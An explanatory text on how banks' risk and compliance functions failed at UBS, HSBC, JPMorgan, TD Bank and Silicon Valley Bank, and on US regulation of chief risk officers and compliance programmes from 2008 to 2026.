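- If they all depend on national house prices and fail together, there is a 10% chance that the top slice loses everything.

Real mortgages were between the two cases, but much closer to the second than the ratings implied. US house prices had not fallen nationwide for decades, so recent data showed little sign of the connection.

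VaR made the top slice look even safer. If the slice's price had a daily volatility of only 0.02%, the one-day 99% VaR on the $700 million would be about $326,000. A trader could hold a very large amount of it while using little of his VaR limit.

### What went wrong at UBS

UBS held tens of billions of dollars of such top slices. In its April 2008 report to shareholders, the bank said its traders had bought protection against the first few per cent of losses on many of them. Because the traders expected prices to fall no further than that, the bank treated these positions as fully hedged and left them out of its VaR. On the $700 million slice, protection against the first 2% of losses would cover $14 million. If the slice lost 30% of its value, or $210 million, UBS would bear the remaining $196 million.

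UBS wrote down $18.7 billion on subprime investments in 2007 and another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. Swissinfo quoted the bank's admission that it had lacked a "comprehensive subprime risk assessment". UBS also based bonuses on gross revenue without formally considering the quality of the earnings, so a trader could earn a bonus by buying a AAA security that yielded slightly more than the bank paid to borrow.

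UBS's supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008), concluded that the bank did not understand the extent of its exposure until August 2007. UBS's risk officers could have vetoed the trades, but they approved them because their own reports showed almost no risk. This makes it unlikely that they knew the danger and lacked the power to act.

The bank's report to its shareholders was partly a defence of its managers, who would rather admit to using a bad model than to being reckless. But the Commission's finding supports the report's account.

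### What the better firms did

Supervisors from five countries compared UBS's competitors in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). Some of the firms that did better had noticed trouble in subprime mortgages in 2006 and discussed it across departments, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge. They valued complicated securities themselves rather than relying on credit ratings. One tested its valuations by selling a small part of its holdings to see what price it could get.

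Stronger firms used several measures of risk and changed the assumptions behind them when markets changed. In weaker firms, business units made decisions in isolation, and layers of management filtered information before it reached senior executives.

This supports the argument about measurement, but it also shows that a better formula would not have been enough, because someone still had to doubt the rating and senior managers had to hear about it. A firm that sells 1% of its CDOs for 80 cents on the dollar learns what buyers will now pay for them, which it could not learn from any model based on old prices.

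The comparison covered only 11 firms, as The CFO's *Stress test* pointed out. The supervisors also judged success too early, on results up to the end of 2007, when Lehman had just reported a record annual profit.

### Did risk officers encourage the risk?

The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) studied the derivatives held by 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) held more swaps, credit derivatives and options traded privately between banks, but not more futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, described banks with CROs as "substantially more likely" to use the riskier kinds of derivatives.

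Pernell and her colleagues suggest that one reason was the way risk managers regained the influence they had lost in the calm markets of the 1990s, which was by promising to increase profits. They stopped presenting themselves as people who reduced risk and instead offered to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", or profit relative to the risk a bank takes.

Judging a business by its risk-adjusted return could favour derivatives. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year on a $100 million loan and must hold $8 million of capital against it, a return of 12.5%. It then pays another bank $300,000 a year to cover any default, and its supervisor lets it reduce the capital to $1.6 million. The bank now earns $700,000 on $1.6 million, or about 44%, and can make five such loans with the capital that one used to need. A CRO using this measure should approve, but if the bank makes all five loans and the other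 bank fails, it has $500 million of unprotected loans and $8 million of capital.

The other reason is what Pernell and colleagues call "organizational licensing". Once a bank appoints someone to manage risk, its trading desk managers may feel less need to police themselves. This resembles Mayer Brown's worry about directors.

Mikes's interviews partly support the argument about profits. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, she found that some risk functions wanted to advise on important decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. The second aim brings a CRO closer to choosing profitable risks.

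The study doesn't prove that CROs caused the increase. A bank that planned to expand in derivatives had good reason to hire a CRO first, and regulators were pressing such banks to do so. A bank can also hold more derivatives without taking more risk, because a swap can cancel a risk as well as create one. Pernell herself noted that many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis and got into much less trouble.

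### Strong risk functions did better

Two studies seem to contradict this. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large American banks. It measures whether the bank had a CRO, how senior the CRO was, how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

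Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it (their shares fell less on their worst days). The pattern also held from 1995 to 2010 as a whole. In an earlier version covering the 74 largest listed banks, Ellul and Yerramilli found that high scorers held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives, which directly conflicts with what the sociologists' work would suggest.

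Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom the chief risk officer (CRO) reported to at up to 372 American banks. Where the CRO reported to the board rather than the chief executive, shareholders lost less in 2007 and 2008 and the bank earned a higher return on equity. More familiar signs of good governance, such as independent directors, were mostly either unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

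The character of the bank could explain both findings. A cautious chief executive may hire a powerful CRO and also avoid subprime mortgages, and the bank would then do well even if the CRO did nothing. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2017) offer some evidence for this. They classed chief executives who owned luxury goods, such as expensive cars and boats, as materialistic, and found that their banks had weaker risk functions and more tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time to reduce this problem, but a bank can change its appetite for risk and its CRO in the same year.

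The three studies measure different things, which makes them easier to reconcile. Pernell and colleagues asked whether a bank had a CRO, Ellul and Yerramilli asked how much standing the risk function had, and Aebi and colleagues asked whom the CRO answered to. A bank could appoint a CRO to please its regulator, pay him a tenth of what the chief executive earned, and let its traders become less careful about risk. It would count as having a CRO in the first study but score badly in the other two.

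The standing of the chief risk officer (CRO) explains most of the evidence but not all of it. Pernell and colleagues think that many CROs had real influence and used it to promote derivatives, so the CRO's aims also matter. Appointing a CRO probably does little by itself, and a powerful one probably helps if the job is to limit losses. None of the studies shows how much a particular bank would gain by changing its CRO's pay or reporting line.

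### What compliance was doing

Most of the exposures that ruined banks were legal, so compliance officers had little to object to. The law allowed UBS to buy AAA securities, HBOS to lend to property developers, and Lehman to raise its own risk limits.

At the end of several quarters, Lehman used a transaction called Repo 105 to remove up to $50 billion from its balance sheet for a few days, which made it look less indebted. It relied on a legal opinion from a British law firm because it could not get one from an American firm. Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, found enough evidence to support legal claims against senior executives over the misleading accounts, but not over the risks that the accounts concealed.

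Compliance also had more to do where banks and lenders dealt with customers. Property Week reported that Moore told MPs HBOS's sales culture had created a danger of selling bond funds and credit insurance to people who didn't understand or need them. In the United States, the subprime lender Ameriquest agreed in January 2006 to pay $325 million to settle claims by 49 states that it had misled borrowers and inflated the value of their homes.

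Such breaches were small compared with the later losses, but they were evidence about the quality of the loans. If a broker records a borrower's income as $60,000 when it is really $30,000, repayments of $18,000 a year look like a manageable 30% of her income but take 60% of it. A compliance officer at the lender would see one false application, while a risk manager at the bank that owns the mortgage bond would see that the default rate in the model is too low. Thousands of such applications mean that many borrowers will default together. The two employees usually worked for different companies, and the risk manager saw only the bond's rating.

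## HSBC and JPMorgan in 2012: two different control failures

In 2012 HSBC had to explain why it had let drug traffickers launder money through its American subsidiary, and JPMorgan Chase how it had lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The JPMorgan losses came from an office whose job was to invest the bank's spare cash safely. HSBC's case looks like a textbook compliance failure, because the bank made a profit by breaking the law, and JPMorgan's looks like a failure of risk management, because it lost money on trades that the law mostly allowed.

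### How drug money passed through HSBC

HSBC bought Bital, Mexico's fifth-largest bank, in 2002 and later renamed it HSBC Mexico. HSBC's head of compliance noted at the time that Bital had "no recognizable compliance or money laundering function". The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012) describes what followed. HSBC accepted the document as part of a settlement, so its lawyers had some say in the wording, but the bank gave up the right to contradict it.

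Cartels smuggled dollars from drug sales in the United States into Mexico, where they found it easier to deposit large amounts of cash. The money then had to get back into the American banking system. HSBC Mexico could wire it through its account at HSBC Bank USA, the American subsidiary, or sell the banknotes to that subsidiary, which traded in bulk cash.

HSBC Bank USA checked wire transfers with an automated system. The bank rated each country as standard, medium, cautionary or high risk, and the system generally left out transfers by customers in countries with the two lowest ratings. The bank gave Mexico the lowest rating from at least 2006 until May 2009, although the State Department had named the country a primary concern for money laundering in 2000. As a result, more than 316,000 transfers from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion, generally went unchecked.

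The banknotes business had no automated system for reviewing transactions, so one or two compliance officers reviewed those of 500 to 600 customers by hand. In April 2006 the Treasury warned banks about drug cash returning from Mexico, and in July the business stopped its monthly checks on other HSBC companies. It bought more than $9.4 billion in cash from HSBC Mexico over the next two and a half years.

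American law also required HSBC Bank USA to investigate any foreign bank that held an account with it, even one with the same owner. But the subsidiary's anti-money-laundering manual exempted other HSBC companies, so a compliance officer who followed it was helping the subsidiary break the law.

Investigators traced at least $881 million of laundered money through HSBC Bank USA. The full amount is unknown because nobody can now check every transfer that the bank failed to monitor. Lanny Breuer, the assistant attorney general who announced the settlement, said traffickers "didn't have to try very hard". Prosecutors said, and HSBC did not contest, that the traffickers had boxes made to fit the teller windows at HSBC Mexico's branches.

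### Four people and 14,000 alerts

From 2003 to 2006, HSBC Bank USA operated under an agreement with its regulators that required it to improve its controls against money laundering. A year after the agreement ended, its anti-money-laundering department had fewer staff than the bank's own plans required, and senior executives told the department to freeze staffing to cut costs.

When the subsidiary's anti-money-laundering director left in 2007, its head of compliance took on that job as well as her own. When the top compliance officer for North America left, HSBC gave the post to the region's general counsel, who kept her existing duties. HSBC's head of compliance in London objected, but the group's head of legal and the regional chief operating officer went ahead to save money.

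By March 2008, four HSBC employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 suspicious transfers a month. If each worked 21 eight-hour days a month, they had about three minutes per transfer. The number of reviewers later rose to about 430, which suggests how understaffed the bank had been.

The low rating for Mexico also kept down the workload of an understaffed department. HSBC Mexico was sending roughly 7,700 transfers a month that the system did not check. If the system had flagged one in ten of them, the four reviewers would have had about 770 more alerts a month. A department that cannot handle its existing alerts has little reason to look for more, though the statement doesn't establish that anyone kept the rating low for this reason.

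### Who knew at HSBC

Staff in Mexico had much better information than the reviewers in the United States. HSBC Mexico offered dollar accounts that were nominally in the Cayman Islands, although customers did all their banking in Mexico. In 2006 its auditors found that 15% of the accounts they examined had no customer identification documents. HSBC Mexico had about 1,500 of these Cayman accounts in 2006 and 35,000 by 2008.

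HSBC Mexico had a committee to decide whether to close suspicious accounts, but business executives repeatedly overruled it. Even when the bank agreed to close an account, closing it could take years. About 675 accounts awaiting closure in December 2008 were still active in 2009.

In February 2008 Mexican officials told HSBC Mexico's chief executive that they had a recording of a drug lord recommending the bank for laundering money. He told the group's chief executive and its heads of legal, audit and compliance. None of them explained to their American colleagues what it might mean for HSBC Bank USA. The North American general counsel, by then also the top compliance officer, learned the full story only in 2010. The group's head of compliance told her that HSBC did not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another".

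HSBC's head of group compliance, David Bagley, resigned during a Senate hearing in July 2012. He testified that his mandate was to advise, escalate and report, and that he lacked the authority to make HSBC's companies around the world follow its standards. The staffing dispute supports his account, even though he had an interest in describing his job narrowly. He objected to merging the two American posts and was overruled. His lack of authority doesn't explain why he failed to warn the American subsidiary, since he could have done that by telephone.

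That December HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charges for five years. According to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion, which combined the $881 million in laundered money with $375 million in transactions that broke American sanctions. Civil penalties of $665 million made up the rest of the settlement. In the sanctions cases, HSBC staff abroad had removed the names of Iranian and other clients from payment messages, much as ABN AMRO's staff had. Prosecutors charged no executives, and the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case* reported that this led some analysts to question whether the government would hold powerful firms to account.

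### What JPMorgan was betting on

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed the deposits that the bank had not lent out. Since 2007 it had also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work like insurance on companies' debts. It bought more of this insurance than it sold, so that the portfolio would make money in a crisis, when the bank's loans would be losing money.

Suppose a bank insures $100 million of corporate bonds for five years and charges 1% a year. If investors become more worried and the going rate rises to 1.2%, the bank earns $200,000 a year less than it would on a new contract. It has lost a little under $1 million, even though no company has defaulted.

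At the end of 2011, JPMorgan's executives wanted the portfolio to use less capital. The traders estimated that closing a third of it would cost about $500 million. Instead, they sold insurance on one group of companies to offset the insurance they had bought on others. This would have reduced the risk if the two prices had moved together, but they didn't. The traders kept adding to the position, and its net size rose from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

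By then the portfolio was so large that other traders had noticed it. According to CERF, they began betting against the unknown "whale" because they expected it to have to sell eventually. The bank could no longer exit its positions without moving prices against itself. On 13 April the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the press reports a "tempest in a teapot". On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, and the total reached about $6.2 billion by the autumn.

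### How a new model halved the risk

JPMorgan limited daily value at risk (VaR) both for the unit and for the whole bank. For four days in January 2012, the unit's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Dimon and the bank's CRO temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. They were told in the request for their approval that the unit would soon have a new model that produced a lower VaR.

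JPMorgan began using the new model at the end of January, and the unit's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not reduced the position, but they could now increase it without breaching the limit.

JPMorgan's own task force later found that the model's author had never built a VaR model before and that the unit's managers had pressed the bank's model reviewers to hurry. Staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula was wrong. To measure how much a default rate had changed, it divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average.

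For example, if a default rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, dividing the difference by the average, 2.1%, correctly gives a change of about 9.5%. The spreadsheet would divide by the sum, 4.2%, and give about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the mistake halved every change and greatly understated the market's volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May and corrected the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

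JPMorgan's case showed the danger of letting banks use their own risk models. The bank had independent reviewers, as the 1996 rules required, but the people who wanted a lower risk estimate set the timetable for the review.

### More than 330 breaches

VaR was only one of the unit's limits. In a March 2013 report on the trades, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's limits and warning levels between January and April 2012.

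One limit allowed the unit to lose no more than $5 million if the price of credit insurance moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The unit's exposure was twice the limit in January and more than eleven times the limit by mid-April, when a move of a tenth of a percentage point could have cost it over $550 million. The unit's risk officers thought the measure was misleading because it handled offsetting positions badly. They discussed replacing it and let the traders continue trading.

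In late February another measure estimated the worst loss over a year at $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the unit's head of market risk, who later testified to the US Senate (*Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1*, 2013), wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The real loss was almost the same, partly by luck, since the measure described an extreme case and was not a forecast. But the figure had roughly tripled since early January, so someone should have found out why before dismissing it.

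The risk officers had a weak position within the unit. Its new CRO, who took over in January, had little experience of managing risk. The unit's risk committee met only three times in 2011, and the task force found that some of its risk staff felt they answered mainly to the managers they oversaw. The risk limits also applied to the investment office as a whole, and none was specific to the credit portfolio, so a few hundred million dollars of risk could look small beside the roughly $350 billion the office managed.

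The task force, led by a JPMorgan executive, concluded that its views on Dimon were consistent with his own. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, suggested that this might be flattery. But the task force also found that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told" (quoted in the magazine CFO), and the board halved his pay. The Senate's investigators, who had no reason to protect him, confirmed the main facts about the limits and the model. They blamed senior managers more heavily than the task force had for misleading investors and regulators.

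### The two failures side by side

| | HSBC | JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew | Executives in Mexico and London knew about the suspicious accounts, and American staff had public warnings about Mexico | Risk officers knew about the breaches and had an estimate of a $6.3 billion loss |
| Who should have acted | Compliance staff, and the business executives who could close accounts | The unit's managers and risk officers, then the bank's CRO |
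| What rule or limit applied | Laws on monitoring transactions and investigating foreign banks | The bank's own risk limits, which executives could raise |
| Why nobody stopped it | The low rating switched off the monitoring, there were too few staff, and London did not pass on the warnings | Risk officers doubted the measures more than the trades, and a new model removed the VaR breach |

Both banks had warnings. At HSBC, the people with the information worked in a different company from those who needed it. The people who had it at JPMorgan worked in the same office as the traders, and they explained the warnings away.

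### How well the contrast holds up

HSBC's failure started with an error of risk assessment. The law required the bank to monitor suspicious transactions but let it judge which countries were high-risk, and HSBC Bank USA rated Mexico as standard risk. JPMorgan made a similar error with its faulty spreadsheet. Both banks' measures of risk were too low, and the controls that depended on them stopped working. Compliance staff were responsible for HSBC's measure, and risk staff for JPMorgan's.

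Some of HSBC's most dangerous business was also lawful. Mexican and Cayman law allowed the dollar accounts, but someone still had to ask whether the bank should offer them to thousands of people it knew almost nothing about. A risk manager asks the same kind of question about a new loan.

HSBC strengthened compliance, which could make it check its customers, and also changed which customers it wanted. It hired hundreds of compliance staff and separated compliance from the legal department in the United States. It also left the banknotes business and ended 109 relationships with other banks because of the risk. Across the group, it applied a more consistent risk appetite, sold 42 businesses and withdrew from nine countries.

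JPMorgan's loss had a lot to do with rules, because its limits were internal rules and the unit broke them hundreds of times. A compliance officer who found 330 breaches of the staff code in four months would probably have reported them, even if he thought the code was badly written. Risk managers expect a few VaR exceptions every year, so they are used to treating a breach as evidence about how accurate the measure is. That habit was disastrous when the unit exceeded one limit elevenfold.

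The loss also led to breaches of the law. As it grew, the traders valued their positions at prices that made the loss look smaller, and the bank later had to reduce its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. According to the SEC, JPMorgan stated in its quarterly report of 10 May that its disclosure controls were effective. The bank paid about $1 billion in penalties, some of them for failing to keep adequate controls and to tell its audit committee about the problems in time.

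The two cases still differ in whether the bank's own leaders could have authorized the conduct. JPMorgan's executives could have raised every risk limit, which would have been foolish but mostly lawful, while HSBC's board had no power to approve the laundering of drug money.

JPMorgan's shareholders bore the losses from its mistake, while HSBC's mistake mostly harmed people outside the bank, including victims of the cartels. A risk manager who looked only at HSBC's losses would have seen a profitable cash business until the bank was fined.

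The OCC, which supervised HSBC Bank USA, had too separated compliance from risk in its ratings, and this hid how serious HSBC's problems were. The Senate subcommittee's July 2012 report on HSBC criticised the OCC for treating weak anti-money-laundering controls as a matter of consumer compliance. Examiners could therefore find dozens of problems without lowering their rating of the bank's management. The OCC promised to change this.

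### Did more staff fix HSBC?

HSBC Bank USA increased its anti-money-laundering staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012, and its new system monitored every wire transfer. Both changes directly addressed the failures of 2006 to 2009.

It was less clear whether the bank would act on what its staff found. BuzzFeed News later reported, based on leaked records, that HSBC had kept doing business with companies its employees had flagged. One of them, Vida Panamá, exchanged $292 million in suspicious transactions before the US Treasury declared it a money-laundering organisation. A lawyer for its owners said the business was legitimate.

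A report of suspicious activity is not proof of a crime, and a bank may lawfully keep an account open after filing one. These records do show that the new staff were noticing things their predecessors would have missed. But staff at HSBC Mexico had also noticed a lot of suspicious activity, and the accounts had stayed open because business executives wanted them open.

### TD Bank, twelve years later

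In October 2024 the American arm of TD Bank, a large Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. TD agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. Unlike HSBC, TD did not receive a deferred prosecution agreement.

TD had the structure that reformers recommend, with a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer, a chief anti-money-laundering officer and an internal audit department. Unlike HSBC's top compliance officer in North America, none of these officers also had to run the legal department.

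The failure was still very similar. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's automated system did not monitor 92% of the bank's transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. HSBC had excluded customers in countries it considered safe, while TD excluded whole types of payment, including most cheques and domestic electronic transfers, so criminals could avoid monitoring by using those types. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and a member of one network gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards.

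TD had also been warned. Regulators fined it in 2013 for failing to report suspicious transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme, and its internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring. But the bank made almost no substantial changes to its automated monitoring system between 2014 and 2022. Prosecutors blamed a budget policy that the bank called the "flat cost paradigm", which held spending constant from year to year even as profits and risks grew.

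The monitoring budget explains more than the organisation chart does. If a bank handles 10% more payments each year and never increases that budget, after eight years it has to check more than twice as many payments with the same money. A separate head of anti-money-laundering can complain, but the people who set the budget have to agree to increase it. If the head accepts the budget and leaves some payments unchecked, independence from the business achieves very little.

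TD's failure counts against the idea that HSBC's main mistake was to combine two jobs. HSBC did that to save money, and TD saved money without doing it. Still, one bank's failure doesn't prove that separation is useless. TD might have done even worse if its compliance staff had reported to the branch managers, and some banks with the same structure have avoided this kind of failure.

TD had held down its compliance budget while it grew. The resulting penalties included fines and an OCC cap of $434 billion on the assets of its American banks, which stopped it from growing there.

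## US rules for bank risk and compliance functions, 2008 to 2026

After the financial crisis, American regulators legally required large banks to have a chief risk officer but left the organisation of compliance mostly to the banks. In October 2008, a month after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the Federal Reserve had already sent its examiners a letter explaining how it thought compliance differed from other risks. The letter, *Compliance Risk Management Programs and Oversight at Large Banking Organizations* (2008), is usually known as SR 08-8.

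The Federal Reserve thought that risk limits suited market and credit losses but not compliance, partly because a bank must obey the law and so can't decide in advance how much law-breaking to accept. Compliance figures are also harder to add up. Risk managers can combine the value at risk (VaR) of a bond desk and a currency desk, but three late reports to the Treasury, one biased lending decision and forty customer complaints don't make a useful total.

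The Federal Reserve wanted a central compliance function to monitor the whole firm because limits wouldn't work. A customer might look harmless both to the branch that holds his savings and to the brokerage that trades his shares, but someone who saw both accounts might notice that he was moving the same money in a circle.

### Can a bank have an appetite for breaches?

The Federal Reserve asked only for a compliance programme "reasonably designed to prevent and detect" breaches. COSO acknowledged in later guidance that no large bank reduces its breaches to zero.

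Suppose a bank issues a million loan agreements a year, and the law requires each one to state the cost of borrowing correctly. Clerks get one in a thousand wrong, so the bank commits 1,000 breaches a year. A second check would cost $3 million and cut the number to 200. If the directors decide not to pay for it, they have accepted 800 preventable breaches a year, whether or not anyone calls this a risk appetite. TD Bank made a far more damaging choice of the same kind when it held its monitoring budget flat.

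But a bank can't use this number the way it uses a loss limit. A lending manager with a limit of $120 million in recession losses can plan to use all of it. If the board gave the head of consumer loans a limit of 1,000 wrong agreements, and her staff had made only 600 by December, she could knowingly leave the next 400 errors uncorrected. She would then be breaking the law on purpose, which the board has no power to permit. The bank can still use the number as an alarm, by investigating whenever errors pass 100 a month and correcting every error it finds.

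The Federal Reserve was right that a bank can't grant allowances for breaking the law. But a bank still sets an overall tolerance for breaches when it decides how much to spend on compliance.

### What SR 08-8 asks of banks

The Federal Reserve wrote in a letter that banks with $50 billion or more in assets would generally need a firmwide compliance programme and a corporate compliance function. A bank of that size with only a few kinds of business could rely on committees of executives instead. The letter is guidance, so a bank doesn't break the law merely by choosing another arrangement.

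The Federal Reserve declined to prescribe a structure for the compliance function. It focused on setting minimum standards for compliance staff who work inside a business and report to its managers. Under these standards, the central compliance function should play a key role in decisions about their careers and pay. If a trading manager and the compliance function disagree about a compliance matter, either compliance or senior managers who run no business line should make the final decision.

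The letter also warns against leaving all compliance testing to internal auditors. Auditors might rate a whole mortgage department as low risk and rarely examine it, even though its controls against racial discrimination need frequent testing.

The compliance function also does not have to monitor every rule. Other departments, such as finance, may be mainly responsible for rules on regulatory reporting and capital, so the people who check whether a bank's capital calculations follow the regulations may not be compliance staff.

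Consumer Compliance Outlook (2009), a Federal Reserve publication, took the letter to mean that the principles of sound risk management apply to compliance just as they do to other risks. On that reading, a bank could put its compliance department under the CRO.

### The CRO becomes a legal requirement

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In section 165(h), it directed the Federal Reserve to require listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board. The committee had to oversee risk management across the company and include at least one expert who had managed risk at a large, complex firm. Congress raised the asset threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

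The Federal Reserve introduced the requirement for a chief risk officer (CRO) in 2014 through Regulation YY. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't mention a CRO, so the Federal Reserve used a broader power in the Act to set risk management standards. Holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets now need both a risk committee and a CRO.

The CRO must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The job includes overseeing risk limits for the whole company, monitoring whether the businesses keep to them, and testing the controls. The CRO must also report weaknesses and emerging risks to the risk committee, and have the weaknesses fixed promptly.

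Under the regulation, the CRO reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. If the CRO reported only to the chief executive, the chief executive could soften a warning before the directors heard it. A CRO who reported only to the committee, which might meet four times a year, could learn of a large deal after the executives had agreed to it. Reporting to both helps less when the directors agree with the chief executive, as they did at Lehman.

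Regulation YY doesn't require the committee's consent before a company dismisses its CRO, which is the protection that David Walker had recommended in Britain.

### The OCC's heightened standards

The OCC, which supervises national banks rather than their parent companies, began telling large banks in 2010 that it expected better risk management. In 2014 it turned these expectations into guidelines, known as the heightened standards, for national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. If a bank falls short, the OCC can require a plan to fix the problem and enforce it.

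As the OCC (2025) summarises them, the standards divide responsibility among three lines of defence: front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. Front line units include the businesses that earn revenue and many of their support departments, but usually not the legal department. Independent risk managers design the bank's overall framework for managing risk.

Under the standards, risk managers who think a lending unit is understating a serious risk should also tell the chief executive and the board or its risk committee. If the chief executive is ignoring the framework, they should tell the directors. The board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, pay and removal of the bank's "chief risk executive", which closes the gap in Regulation YY for banks the OCC supervises.

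In the 2014 standards, compliance is one of eight categories of risk, alongside credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, strategic and reputation risk. The OCC counts any unit that controls risk across the bank as part of independent risk management, so a compliance department would normally belong there. But a bank may have several chief risk executives, each one level below the chief executive, so the head of compliance could be one of them or could work for the chief risk officer.

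| | CRO | Head of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirement | Regulation YY | Guidance in SR 08-8; the law requires a named officer only for money laundering |
| Reporting line | Risk committee and chief executive | Left to the bank, though compliance reports significant matters to the board or a committee |
| Experience | Managing risk at large, complex financial firms | No particular background |
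| Reports to directors | At least every quarter | No fixed interval |
| Pay | Must be consistent with an objective view of risk | Must not depend on the results of the business overseen |

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, had no CRO for about eight months in 2022. Its CRO stepped down in April, and the successor started around the end of the year. The bank collapsed in March 2023. Its parent had about $210 billion in assets, so Regulation YY required the parent to have a CRO, but the regulation sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. The OCC's standards did not apply to the bank because it had a state charter.

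The bank's deposits grew quickly in 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. The bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. By the end of the year, the unrealised loss on the bonds it planned to hold until they matured was about $15 billion, almost as much as its shareholders' equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the authorities closed the bank on 10 March.

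In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks, and Federal Reserve supervisors for failing to act forcefully enough. It found that the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank made this risk look smaller by assuming, on weak evidence, that customers would keep their deposits there for longer.

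The assumption matters because higher rates make a bank's low-interest deposits more valuable to it, which partly offsets the loss on its bonds. For example, a bank might have $90 billion of deposits and $100 billion of bonds that lose 6% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point.

| Assumption about deposits | Loss on bonds | Offset from deposits | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective life of three years | $6.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
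| Effective life of five years | $6.0 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Customers leave at once | $6.0 billion | None | $6.0 billion |

Moving from three years to five cuts the measured loss by more than half, although the bank holds the same bonds. JPMorgan's new VaR model had a similar effect for its credit traders in 2012.

The vacancy probably didn't cause the failure. The bank bought most of the bonds, and first exceeded its limits, while it had a CRO. The vacancy may still have made things worse, because a forceful CRO could have pressed the bank to raise capital in mid-2022, when its share price was much higher than in March 2023. But the executives who changed the deposit assumption might have ignored that advice too.

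The vacancy is better evidence of how little the bank relied on its CRO. The bank left the post empty during the fastest rise in interest rates for decades, while its main risk grew every month. A careful search for a good candidate does not easily explain that delay. Compliance officers had no legal grounds for objecting to the bonds.

According to the review, the directors often treated supervisors' criticisms as a compliance exercise rather than a question of risk. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A bank can close such a finding by writing a policy or setting up a committee, without selling any bonds to reduce its risk.

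Barr concluded that supervisors should act sooner and that the Federal Reserve had weakened its standards when it relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2019. Jeremy Newell, a banking lawyer, told Congress in 2023 that supervision had become "overwhelmingly focused on examining processes" instead of a bank's financial condition. The OCC later quoted him in support of its reforms.

The review partly supports both of them. In three successive annual examinations, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were slow, as Barr argued. They had also issued many other findings before they issued one about the most dangerous problem, which fits Newell's complaint.

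### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, American regulators have mostly sided with Newell. SR 08-8 is still in place, but several related rules and practices have changed or may soon change.

| Subject | Change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SR 08-8 | No longer mentions reputational risk | In force, last revised in October 2025 |
| OCC heightened standards | Asset threshold would rise from $50 billion to $700 billion | Proposed in December 2025 |
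| OCC recovery planning guidelines | Withdrawn | Final since March 2026 |
| Formal criticism by the OCC and FDIC | Needs a breach of law or a material financial risk | In force since 2 November 2026 |
| Breaches of law at OCC banks | Would divide into "substantive" and "technical" | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Money-laundering programmes | Supervisors would generally act only on "significant or systemic" failures to carry out a programme | Proposed in April and July 2026 |

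The higher threshold would cut the number of banks under the heightened standards from 38 to eight, and the number of banking groups from 31 to five. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) include no final version of the proposal up to 13 November.

The OCC argues that the standards are extremely prescriptive and justified only for the largest banks. It says directors of smaller banks could spend their time on strategy and serious risks instead of approving documents, and examiners could do the same. The excluded banks would still have to operate safely, and the OCC could apply the standards to any that were unusually complex. It expects the rest to design their own frameworks voluntarily, according to American Banker's *OCC moves to limit toughest standards to megabanks*.

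The OCC estimates that the paperwork takes each bank 3,776 hours, roughly two people's work for a year, which is very little for a bank with $50 billion in assets. The estimate leaves out much of the cost, such as risk managers' salaries and directors' time, but a bank would need risk managers anyway.

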